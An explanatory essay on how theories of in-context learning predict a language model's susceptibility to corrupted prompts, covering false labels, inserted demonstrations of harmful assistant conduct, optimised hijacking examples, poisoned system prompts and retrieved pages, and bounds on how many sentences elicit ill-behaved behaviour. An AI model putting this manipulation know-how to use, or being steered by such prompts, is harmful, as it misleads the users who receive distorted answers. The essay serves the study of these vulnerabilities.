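# What mechanistic theories of in-context learning predict about its manipulability

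## In-context learning and the ways a prompt can be corrupted

In-context learning is a language model's ability to adapt to a task using material in the prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term and introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3% with no worked examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

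A prompt of this kind can be very short:

> A tender, funny film. → positive
> Two hours I will never get back. → negative
> The whole cast is superb. → positive
> Dull from the first scene to the last. →

A model that continues with "negative" has picked up the task, although no line names it. Each of the first three lines is a demonstration (also called a shot), made of an input and its answer. The last line is the query. In a blog post, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab point out that such a prompt shows what the inputs are like, which labels are available, how the text is laid out, and which label goes with which input. Someone can change only the last of these and leave the other three intact, so the prompt still looks like an ordinary labelling task.

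Models adapt to instructions, roles and facts stated earlier in the text, as well as to labelled pairs. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) counts all of these as in-context learning and observes that most theoretical work has dealt only with labelled pairs. This gap matters for manipulation because some ways to corrupt a prompt involve no labelled pairs.

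### Tokens, heads and log-odds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation, and revises these lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token to another. A head gives each earlier token a weight, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current token's activation. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each.

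At the end of the film prompt only two continuations matter, the normal answer and the one an attacker wants. The log-odds compare them:

L = ln( P(unwanted answer) / P(normal answer) )

L is the natural log of the ratio of the unwanted answer's probability to the normal answer's. It is zero when the two answers are equally likely and negative when the normal answer is more likely. L is about 2.2 when the odds are nine to one for the unwanted answer, and about 4.6 when they are 99 to one. If the two probabilities sum to 1, then P(unwanted answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−L).

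Equal steps in L can change the probability by very different amounts. Adding 2.4 to L multiplies the odds by 11. If the model starts out nearly certain, this raises the probability of the unwanted answer from 1% to 10%, which nobody who reads only the final answers will notice. If the model starts at even odds, the same step raises it from 50% to 92%. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found curves of this shape in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. As they added up to 128 demonstrations of an unusual persona, the probability of matching behaviour hardly moved at first, rose steeply around one half and then levelled off. A prompt can therefore be close to the steep part of the curve without any sign of it in the answers.

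### Four kinds of corruption

A corrupted example is a demonstration that someone has falsified, altered or inserted to change the model's answer to the query. The text may contain no sign of the corruption. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, which an honest but eccentric user might also have written.

The simplest method is to put a false label beside a review and leave the review itself unchanged. Random false labels follow no pattern, but permuted labels follow a consistent rule that a model can learn, such as "negative" for every favourable review. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested consistent false rules with 700 pseudo-scientific theories, each supported by several consistent demonstrations. Of the six frontier models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the false rule least often, in 40% of its responses, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash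 most often, in 82%. The demonstrations misled models more than the stated theory did. When Li and colleagues removed the demonstrations from prompts for Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, the share of factual answers (among answers that matched either the facts or the false rule) rose by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 8 points when they removed only the sentence stating the theory.

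The scoring is debatable, since people who supply an odd rule often want the model to follow it. Here the only signs that they didn't were cues in the wording, such as describing the rule as somebody's personal theory. But an attacker benefits from the same ambiguity about whether a rule is meant to be followed.

An attacker can also insert demonstrations of unwanted conduct, in which an assistant does something the model would normally avoid, such as answering a harmful request or agreeing with a manipulative statement. The prompt may contain no honest demonstrations to counteract, but the inserted ones must still overcome the model's prior, which is the probability the model assigns to a behaviour before it reads any demonstration.

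An attacker creates specially altered examples by searching for a change to an input, a label or both that pushes the prediction as far as possible toward a chosen answer. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) call this hijacking in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, and distinguish it from jailbreaking, where any unsafe response counts as a success. They measure an attack by the number of examples it alters, and they proved that altering one is enough to hijack a much simplified model that solves regression problems. A single false label in the film prompt also corrupts one example, but nobody has optimised it, so we should not expect it to have the same effect.

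The last kind of corruption uses correct demonstrations that mislead. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 film-review demonstrations. They flipped the sentiment of some or all of the reviews, mostly by adding a negation, and changed the labels to match, so checking the labels would have found no errors. With all 32 edited, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neutral factual sentences in the same positions did only mild harm, so disruption alone does not explain the fall. The largest models of two newer families, Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5, were almost unaffected.

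True statements can also mislead models outside demonstrations. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models a passage that was accurate but about the wrong year, place or namesake. Of the answers the models had got right without a passage, 29.3% switched to the wrong option it suggested. A false passage supporting the same wrong option switched 75.4%. Adding a correct passage nearly eliminated the effect of the accurate but misplaced one, reducing it to 0.9%, but the false passage still switched 21.0% of answers.

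### Who can plant them

A user controls their own message and can fill it with as many demonstrations as fit in the context window (the longest text the model accepts). They can use all four kinds of corruption, though finding specially altered examples usually requires more than chat access. Anwar and colleagues searched for theirs with full knowledge of the model's weights.

The author of a web page or file has less control over the prompt. If a search tool retrieves the page, its text appears alongside passages the author has never seen. False statements and inserted demonstrations can enter the prompt this way. So can true but misplaced statements, even without an attacker, as when a search tool returns last year's figure.

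An attacker can also corrupt a source that many prompts share, such as a library of stored examples from which an application builds its prompts, or the system prompt, which is the text an operator places before every conversation. Relabelling a few reviews there can change the answers other users receive. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) describes how false worked examples in the system prompt distort the answers to later users whose queries resemble those examples. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), traditional defences may struggle to detect such attacks because the model's weights don't change.

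### A number or a share

The minimum corruption needed to manipulate a model can be measured as a number of examples or as a share of the context. The same number is a smaller share of a longer prompt, and which of the two an attacker controls depends on what the attacker can change. The author of a retrieved page contributes a fixed number of examples, whose share shrinks as the application adds other material. A person who has reversed one label in ten in a shared library of reviews controls a share. An application that draws 16 reviews at random from that library gets an average of 1.6 reversed labels per prompt, and about 18% of its prompts get none. If it draws 160, it gets around 16.

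An estimator's breakdown point is the share of contaminated data it can tolerate before its result becomes arbitrarily wrong. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) notes that this is 0% for the mean and 50% for the median. One sufficiently extreme value can shift the mean by any amount, whether the sample has 16 values or 160, while shifting the median that far takes about 8 values in the smaller sample and 80 in the larger. Since the data are the same in both cases, the difference comes entirely from the procedure that processes them. An account of in-context learning proposes such a procedure, so it also predicts whether the number or the share of corrupted examples matters.

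In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that 250 documents planted a hidden behaviour in all of them, while 100 did not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a certain percentage of the training data. Training changes the weights and a prompt does not, so we can't assume the result applies to prompts. Some evidence suggests that proportion matters there. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), Llama-3 had to pick out harmful sentences from a long text. With the number of harmful sentences held fixed, it found fewer of them as the number of harmless ones increased.

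Many experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of corrupted demonstrations from the effect of their share of the prompt. Qiu and colleagues kept the film prompt at 32 demonstrations while they varied how many were edited, so number and share rose together. Studies of inserted conduct often use only corrupted demonstrations, so the share is always 100% and only the number varies. A better design holds the number or the share constant while varying the other. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, corrupted exactly one demonstration and lengthened the prompt around it, to a maximum of eight demonstrations. The models had to infer a rule, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case, and the harm persisted even when the other seven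 demonstrations were correct. This is evidence against simple majority voting, but eight demonstrations is a short prompt, and dilution may only appear in longer ones.

### The film-review prompt

We compare the accounts using one small prompt of 16 film reviews, eight favourable and eight hostile, each labelled "positive" or "negative". We reverse *m* of the labels at random positions in the list, half from favourable reviews and half from hostile ones (or as near to half as possible when *m* is odd). This keeps the two labels about equally common, so a model gains nothing by merely repeating the more common one. The query is a new, plainly favourable review, so "positive" is the normal answer and "negative" the unwanted one.

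With *m* = 0, every label is correct. With *m* = 8, the labels favour neither the correct rule nor the reversed one. With *m* = 16, they all follow the reversed rule, so a model that answers "negative" is still learning from its context. L may rise above zero as *m* increases, and the smallest *m* at which it does is the crossover point for that query. Experimenters more often report the attack success rate, the share of many test queries that receive the unwanted answer.

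The longer version has 160 reviews, half of them favourable, and is otherwise the same. At 40 tokens a review, it needs 6,400 tokens, about three times what GPT-3 could accept in 2020, while the short version needs 640. Four reversed labels are 25% of the short prompt and 2.5% of the long one. Suppose a model crosses over at *m* = 8 on the short prompt. That fits "eight false labels are enough" and "half the labels are enough" equally well. On the long prompt, the model would cross over at 8 again if it takes a fixed number of false labels, and at 80 if it takes a fixed share. A crossover at 25, say, would mean that neither description is right by itself.

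### Four accounts at different levels

Researchers do not fully understand how in-context learning works, as the overview *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) acknowledges. Four accounts have had the most to say about it:

- **Implicit Bayesian inference:** the model uses the demonstrations as evidence about which of the tasks it met in training is under way, and answers accordingly.
- **Implicit gradient descent:** a pass through the layers has much the same effect as briefly training a small predictor on the demonstrations.
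- **Induction-head copying:** certain attention heads find an earlier passage like the present one and promote whatever followed it.
- **Task retrieval:** the demonstrations evoke a task vector, an internal activation that stands for a task the model already knows, and this activation steers the answer.

These theories may be compatible. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models and compares it with the study of flight, where all birds face the same aerodynamic problem and flapping and soaring are different ways to solve it. The paper places Bayesian models at the level of what is computed and induction heads at the level of parts. Gradient descent is a procedure. Task retrieval belongs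 to two levels because it refers to both a procedure (identify the task, then perform it) and an activation that researchers can locate in the network.

The Bayesian and mechanistic accounts can still conflict. If the Bayesian calculation predicts that the answer will flip at nine reversed labels, but the attention heads that produce the answer flip it at three, the accounts disagree about the same prompt, and assigning them to different levels of explanation doesn't reconcile them. Ku and colleagues regard such a mismatch as useful because it shows where the ideal calculation fails to describe the system and an explanation in terms of procedure or parts is needed instead.

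Some direct evidence also suggests that two mechanisms can operate together. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words that traced paths through two hidden networks, a grid and a ring. When the two were mixed evenly, the model's activations represented both layouts in separate directions, whereas pure copying of word pairs should have produced a single blend. Transplanting late-layer activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt transferred almost all of the preference for the grid. This preference extended to links that had never appeared in the ring prompt, though for those links the effect appeared only in later layers. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take the delay as a sign that local copying still contributes, and conclude that the model infers the overall structure and copies recent transitions in parallel.

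## What implicit Bayesian inference predicts

On the Bayesian account, a prompt is evidence about what kind of text it comes from. Each reversed label multiplies the odds of the reversed rule by some factor, each correct label divides them, and the answer flips when the reversed rule becomes more likely than the correct one. To predict when this happens, we need to know how unlikely the reversed rule was at the start and how much each example changes the odds.

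### Concepts behind documents

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known version of the account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They suppose that every training document has a concept behind it, a hidden variable that governs what tends to follow what. In short biographies, for example, a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. A model that infers the concept from the first few sentences predicts the rest better, so ordinary training rewards this inference.

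The same ability can then work on a list of examples. After one line stating that Albert Einstein was German and another that Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3's likeliest continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". On this view, GPT-3 has not learned a new task from the two lines. They have only narrowed down which familiar kind of text it should continue. Its prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

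P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

If the weights pile up on one concept as examples accumulate, the model has in effect selected that concept. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens under the following assumptions:

- The model reproduces the statistics of its training text exactly.
- Each training document comes from one concept, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model (a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each).
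- The examples in the prompt are independent, equally long and all generated from the same concept, which is one of those behind the training text.
- The separator between examples, such as a line break, is not much likelier under one concept than another, and examples begin roughly as text after a separator usually does.
- Every concept has some prior probability, and the prompt's concept rules out no token or transition completely.

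A prompt still differs from a natural document at the junctions between examples. In a real biography, "German" would be followed by an occupation, not by "Mahatma Gandhi", so each junction adds noise. The proof requires the evidence within an example to outweigh this noise. For every rival concept, Xie and colleagues add up the Kullback–Leibler divergences over the tokens of one example. Each divergence is the average log-ratio between the probability of the token under the prompt's distribution and its probability under the rival. If the total exceeds the error terms from the junctions, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and in the limit of infinitely many examples, the model's top answer is the best possible one. If it doesn't, the rival must predict nearly the same tokens, and the remaining error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of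 an example.

Long examples carry more evidence about the task than short ones, and the label is only part of that evidence. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab use this to explain how a model could tolerate random labels. When the task is classifying the sentiment of reviews, for example, the rest of the prompt still points to that task, and the model has already learned in training which label goes with which kind of review.

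To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial training set, GINC, with five concepts and about 10 million tokens. Small transformers trained on it became more accurate as the prompt gained examples, up to 64, and as the examples grew longer. In-context learning disappeared when the training text had only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. It also disappeared when the training text had random transitions, so varied text alone was not sufficient.

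That last failure matters for manipulation because, if no training document resembled a list of reversed labels, the reversed rule would have a prior of zero and no number of false labels could establish it. But the Stanford AI Lab post describes GPT-3 learning to map sports to animals and vegetables to sports, a task unlikely to have appeared in its training data. The post suggests that a concept may be a combination of parts, such as a familiar task and a familiar operation like swapping. A reversed sentiment rule is an easy combination, so its prior is probably small but not zero. If concepts can be combined this way, however, we can no longer use the account to predict which tasks a model cannot learn in context.

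### From prior odds to a crossover point

Take just two concepts, the correct rule and the reversed one. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after the prompt are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two rules give the prompt. If the examples are independent once the rule is fixed, that ratio has one factor per example, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

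log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ ln( P(example | reversed rule) / P(example | correct rule) )

In the film-review prompt, the reviews are equally likely under both rules, so only the labels contribute. Suppose the model expects one label in ten to be wrong whichever rule applies. A reversed label then has probability 0.9 under the reversed rule and 0.1 under the correct one, so it adds ln 9, about 2.2. A correct label subtracts 2.2. Suppose also that the prior odds are 99 to 1 against the reversed rule, which makes the log prior odds −4.6. With *m* reversed labels among *n* reviews:

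log posterior odds = −4.6 + 2.2 × (2*m* − *n*)

The total first rises above zero at *m* = 10 for 16 reviews and at *m* = 82 for 160 reviews. If there are no honest examples, three of the attacker's are enough, because 3 × 2.2 is more than 4.6 and 2 × 2.2 is slightly less.

In a mixed prompt, the reversed labels need to outnumber the correct ones by a fixed margin, here a little over two, so the crossover comes at half the prompt plus about one label. As the prompt grows from 16 to 160 reviews, the required number of reversed labels rises from 10 to 82, while the required share falls from 63% to 51%. The same calculation therefore predicts that the crossover depends mostly on the share of reversed labels in a mixed prompt, but only on their number when the prompt has no correct labels.

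The change is also abrupt. In the short prompt, the probability of the reversed rule rises from 1% with eight reversed labels to 45% with nine and 98.5% with ten. If the same 10% noise applies to the answer to the query, the model's probability of answering "negative" stays between 10% and 90%, but it still crosses 50% between nine and ten reversed labels.

Nobody knows what noise rate a language model assumes, so it is worth varying the 10%:

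| Expected share of wrong labels | Crossover among 16 | Crossover among 160 | Crossover with no honest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 81 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 82 | 3 |
| 30% | 11 | 83 | 6 |
| 40% | 14 | 86 | 12 |

As the expected noise increases, the number of examples needed without opposing examples goes from 2 to 12, but the results for mixed prompts hardly change until the expected noise is very high. Predictions about inserted examples therefore depend much more heavily on estimated quantities than predictions about long mixed prompts do.

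The expected noise rate also limits the influence of a single label. At 10% noise, adding one label can shift the log-odds by at most 2.2, but this limit grows without bound as the expected noise approaches zero, so Bayesian inference does not guarantee bounded influence. The limit also does not cover the text of an example. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, every token counts as evidence, so a long input that is much more likely under one concept could shift the odds much more than its label does.

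If the examples' contributions simply add up, their order should make no difference. But when Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the same four examples in GINC, accuracy differed by 10% to 40% between orders. The noise at the junctions may depend on the order, but the simple sum doesn't account for an effect of that size.

### Why a small prior gives little protection

On this account, training an assistant to avoid harmful conduct lowers the prior on that conduct. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked how much protection a low prior provides. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, with prior *p*, and a well-behaved one, with prior 1 − *p*. Their main assumption is that the two remain distinguishable, meaning that each new ill-behaved sentence raises the log-odds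 of the ill-behaved component by more than β on average, however much ill-behaved text came before. They also assume that the ill-behaved component keeps behaving badly after any prompt.

They prove that some prompt then brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the ill-behaved component's, on a scale from −1 to +1, and that the prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

( ln(1/*p*) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 ) / β

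The guaranteed length depends on the prior only through its logarithm. If training makes a behaviour a million times less likely, ln(1/*p*) grows by 13.8, which at β = 5 adds fewer than three sentences to the guaranteed length. The behaviour is unreachable only if its prior is exactly zero, and training that merely discourages the behaviour does not reduce the prior to zero.

Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for models in Meta's Llama family. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so they used fine-tuned models as stand-ins. They estimated ln(1/*p*) at between 18 and 30, or priors from about one in 66 million to one in 10 trillion, and β at between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the extremes of these ranges give guaranteed lengths of two to seven sentences. For Llama 2 13B chat, a fitted curve put the change at about three sentences, close to where they observed it.

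If well-behaved text comes first, the guaranteed length grows roughly linearly with the length of that text, just as each honest label in the film prompt cancels a reversed one. The model's own refusals have the same effect because they become part of the context, so a user who proceeds in small steps over a conversation needs more text in total. Generating several answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds much less to the guaranteed length. With 100 answers at β = 5, it increases by about one sentence.

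The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt of a given length exists, but other text of that length may not work. The lengths are upper bounds, so shorter prompts may succeed.

The distinguishability assumption is the part of the result most open to challenge. Wolf and colleagues show that the result still holds under a weaker version, in which the evidence from the *n*th sentence falls off as β/*n*^η. With η below 1, the total evidence still grows without limit, in proportion to *n*^(1−η). If η were above 1, the total would level off, and a behaviour with a small enough prior would stay out of reach however long the prompt. Whether a rare behaviour is always reachable therefore depends on how quickly the evidence from each additional sentence shrinks, which has to be measured.

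Their measurements also suggest that safety training does more than lower a prior. The estimated β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour both rarer and more distinctive, so that each sentence of it is stronger evidence. If they are right, the two effects partly cancel.

### A formula for the whole curve

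Bigelow and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) turned the running total into a formula and fitted it to real models, using prompts that contained only demonstrations of the target behaviour. If every demonstration carried the same amount of evidence, the log-odds would rise in a straight line with the number of demonstrations, N. Earlier researchers had found that a model's error on the next example falls as a power of the number it has already seen. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the *n*th example adds evidence in proportion to 1/*n*^α. These contributions add up to γN^(1−α), where γ sets the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly the evidence from each new example shrinks. Wolf and colleagues derived the same form for fading distinguishability.

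They also varied the prior, by means of activation steering. The experimenter adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it processes the prompt. To find the vector, they subtract the model's average activation on one set of texts from its average on a contrasting set. If the log-odds of a concept depend linearly on the activation, then adding *m* copies of the vector shifts the log-odds by a constant multiple of *m*, whatever the prompt contains. In Bayes' rule, the term that does not depend on the prompt is the prior, so steering acts as a change of prior. The complete formula is:

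L = *a*·*m* + *b* + γN^(1−α)

Here *m* is the strength of steering, not a number of reversed labels. The constant *a* measures how strongly the model responds to steering, and *b* is the log prior odds without it. Setting L to zero gives the crossover point:

N* = [ −(*a*·*m* + *b*) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

With γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the crossover is at 6² = 36 demonstrations if *b* = −6 (odds of about 400 to 1 against the behaviour), and at 12² = 144 if *b* = −12 (about 160,000 to 1). Without the discount, the same change in *b* would move it from 6 to 12. Because each added demonstration counts for less, a low prior is a better defence than the undiscounted theorem suggests, though enough demonstrations still overcome it. The discount also amplifies the effect of steering. At *b* = −6, a steering term of −3 raises the crossover from 36 to 81, and a term of +3 lowers it to 9.

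The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Three sets cover the "dark triad" of personality traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For half of the statements in each set, the answer that fits the persona is "yes", so a general tendency to agree cannot produce the result. Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations, at many steering strengths, and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts for each combination. They fitted the four constants separately for each persona and model.

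To test the fit, they repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed values averaged 0.98 over the five personas for probabilities and was 0.97 for crossover points. Both correlations were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, while Qwen-2.5-7B had 0.98 for probabilities and 0.91 for crossover points. The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, but that model adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations. The formula can fit this difference by adjusting its constants, but it does not predict it.

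Another task is closer to the film prompt. The models had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, with the three labels permuted by a fixed rule. The correlation was 0.96, and the models needed many more demonstrations than for the personas. Bayesian inference would require more demonstrations if the permuted rule had a lower prior or if each example carried less evidence for it, but we cannot tell which from the number of demonstrations alone.

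### What the fit establishes

The correlations show that one smooth formula describes how demonstrations and steering combine. They are weaker evidence that the model performs Bayesian inference, mainly because of α. Bayes' rule with independent examples gives α = 0, but the actual value comes from fitting, and the power law behind it comes from earlier observations of language models rather than from probability theory. There may be a Bayesian reason for discounting later examples, since a hundred statements of the same outlook overlap and the later ones add little. If so, the overlap between examples should predict α before anyone fits the curve, but Bigelow and colleagues did not attempt this.

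The held-out test behind the 0.98 is also narrow. It held out steering strengths, not prompt lengths, so the fit used results at all 25 lengths. The test therefore does not show that measurements with up to 20 demonstrations can predict what happens at 100. Many of the results also lie on a long plateau near probability 1, where any S-shaped curve with its midpoint in the right place would fit well. The correlation for crossover points could also be high even if the predictions were consistently too high or too low.

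At large steering strengths, the answers drifted towards even odds, even after long prompts, and in one smaller model steering had no clear effect. Within the range where steering works, it produces an additive shift, as a change of prior would. The vector could also produce this shift by acting on the answer directly, without changing any belief about the persona.

Averaging across prompts can hide how few demonstrations the most effective prompt needs. Suppose that each of 100 prompts flips the model suddenly, but at a different point between 10 and 60 demonstrations. The average would still rise smoothly and cross over somewhere in the middle, although the most effective prompt needed only 10. Bigelow and colleagues say that their formula fits averages better than raw data. It therefore predicts the effect of a typical set of demonstrations, and can greatly overstate how many an attacker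 needs after choosing among sets.

Every demonstration in the experiments supported the target, so the results don't bear directly on the film prompt, where honest labels oppose the reversed ones. The derivation suggests extending the formula by applying the discount to the difference between the two counts. With the earlier prior and noise rate and α = 0.5, the crossover moves from 10 to 13 of 16 labels and from 82 to 94 of 160. Without honest examples, it moves from 3 to 5. The share of labels needed for the crossover still approaches one half as the prompt grows, but much more slowly. This is an extrapolation, since the discount was measured on unanimous examples and may not apply to conflicting ones.

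The formula also compares a single concept with its absence, but real prompts may suggest more than two explanations. *Stories in Space* (2026) instead treats in-context learning as a path through a space of many concepts, and notes that work on lists of examples has mostly seen steady movement in one direction. A third concept can matter even in the film prompt. With 10 of 16 labels reversed, the best explanation may be that the labels are random. If random labelling and the reversed rule start out equally likely, random labelling has 98% of the probability at that point. The crossover is still at ten, because random labels favour neither answer, but the probability of "negative" there is only 51%, compared with 89% with two concepts. It takes 13 reversed labels to reach 88%. Reporting only the most likely answer would hide this difference.

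A more basic difficulty is that the prior is also fitted. If researchers learn *b* from the same curve it is supposed to explain, they can attribute a late crossover to a low prior and an early one to a high prior, so neither counts against the theory. Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to explain where the prior comes from. In their experiment with word sequences from a grid and a ring, they replaced *b* with a baseline minus a penalty for complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to list the links (96 for the grid and 64 for the ring). The fitted penalty was positive, and Llama-3.1-8B needed more context to adopt the grid. But two structures give only two priors, and a baseline and a penalty can match any two numbers exactly, so only the sign of the penalty could have contradicted the theory. A third and fourth structure would provide a real test, and so would an estimate of how often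 reversed labels occur in training text.

### Whether language models update by Bayes' rule

Other researchers have looked for Bayesian inference without relying on the shape of a learning curve. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closest to the setting of Xie and colleagues in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models and computed what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after each token. A linear readout of the models' activations at the best layer accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in these beliefs. This is good evidence that language models not trained for the purpose represent something like a Bayesian posterior. But this posterior is over the hidden state within a process, and the Bayesian account of manipulation needs a posterior over which rule is in force.

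Language models look much less Bayesian on explicit reasoning tasks. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether their beliefs are coherent and whether they reach a known correct posterior, and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, compared Gemma-2 9B with an ideal Bayesian assistant that recommends one of three flights and learns a user's preferences over five rounds. Without extra training, Gemma matched the ideal assistant's recommendation about a third of the time, as expected by chance. It matched 84% of the time after fine-tuning on the ideal assistant's recommendations and 69% after fine-tuning on the users' actual choices. The network can therefore approximate Bayesian updating on this task, but ordinary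 training had not led it to do so.

A defender of the account can reply that training text contains many lists of labelled reviews but few records of someone inferring numerical preferences about flights. Exact Bayesian behaviour is also an idealisation. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) note in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* that it holds only for a perfectly trained transformer whose data came from a prior over tasks, and that trained models only approximate it. The reply is reasonable for flights, but it also weakens the prediction for reversed labels, which are rare in training text too. The account gives the least guidance about whether the model will follow Bayes' rule at all when the concept is unfamiliar, as an attacker's rule usually is.

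## What implicit gradient descent predicts

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error on some examples. According to the gradient-descent account of in-context learning, a model's attention layers compute what a small temporary predictor would answer after a few steps of such training on the demonstrations. If so, a corrupted demonstration acts as bad training data, and the damage it does depends on how large an error it causes and how closely its input resembles the query.

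### One attention layer as one step of training

The simplest predictor multiplies each number in the input x by a weight and adds up the results, which we write as w·x. For N demonstrations with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, its loss is half the average squared error:

loss = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with step size η adds (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ to the weights. If the weights start at zero, the prediction for the query after this step is:

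prediction = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query)

Each demonstration contributes its label, multiplied by the similarity between its input and the query.

An attention head's weighted mix of earlier tokens is a sum of almost the same form. The head scores each earlier token by comparing it with the current one, and a function called softmax normally turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) left out the softmax, which gives linear attention. They stored each demonstration's input and label together in a single token, and chose the head's matrices so that it compares only the inputs and passes on only the labels. With its output scaled by η/N, the head writes exactly the prediction above into the query's empty label slot. Each further layer can carry out another step of gradient descent.

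In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) gave a different construction, which needs several layers to take one gradient descent step on a single example. They also showed that a transformer can carry out ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training might never produce them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples in ten dimensions. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and the two made nearly identical predictions even on larger inputs than those used in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that a single layer of this kind cannot do better than one step of gradient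 descent.

The match with gradient descent is looser for more realistic networks. Deeper linear models outperformed plain gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant of it that also transforms the inputs between steps. A single softmax head could not reproduce a gradient descent step, although two heads can approximate it if one subtracts an offset from the other's output. In language, an input and its label occupy separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer model learned to copy each label next to its input in the first layer, and its accuracy then jumped to that of one gradient descent step.

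Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithm that best fits a model's predictions changes with the model's depth. On eight-dimensional problems, a single step of gradient descent fit one-layer models best, though still poorly. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled ordinary least squares. With noisy labels, the best-fitting ridge penalty matched the one derived from Bayesian regression, so the gradient descent and Bayesian accounts can coincide. "Implicit gradient descent" is therefore a loose name for a family of regression methods, which can respond differently to corrupted data.

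### How far one label can move the answer

Suppose all inputs are identical, with x·x = 1, every label is +1, and η = 1. The prediction is then the average label, +1. If an attacker changes one of 16 labels to −31, the labels add up to 15 − 31 = −16 and the prediction becomes −1. With 160 examples, the changed label has to be −319 to produce the same prediction, because 159 − 319 = −160. One changed label is enough at either length, but its magnitude must grow with the number of examples. More steps of gradient descent would not change the prediction, because the average is also the least-squares solution.

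If labels can only be +1 or −1, the average turns negative only when more than half of them are false, which means at least 9 of 16 or 81 of 160. The film-review prompt gives the same result if we code favourable reviews and the label "positive" as +1, and hostile reviews and the label "negative" as −1. Label times input is then +1 for every correct label and −1 for every reversed one. The same procedure can therefore fail after one corrupted example or still work with nearly half of them corrupted, depending on which values an attacker can write.

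A word label such as "negative" can't be made 31 times as large, but an extreme input can have the same effect. In the one-step formula, a label of −1 on an input 31 times as large as the others also contributes −31. Real transformers limit this effect because they rescale activations before each layer and because softmax weights sum to one. With softmax, a single false label outweighs the correct ones in a head only if it receives more than half of the attention. An attacker would need to find an input that attracts this much attention, but its values wouldn't need to be extreme.

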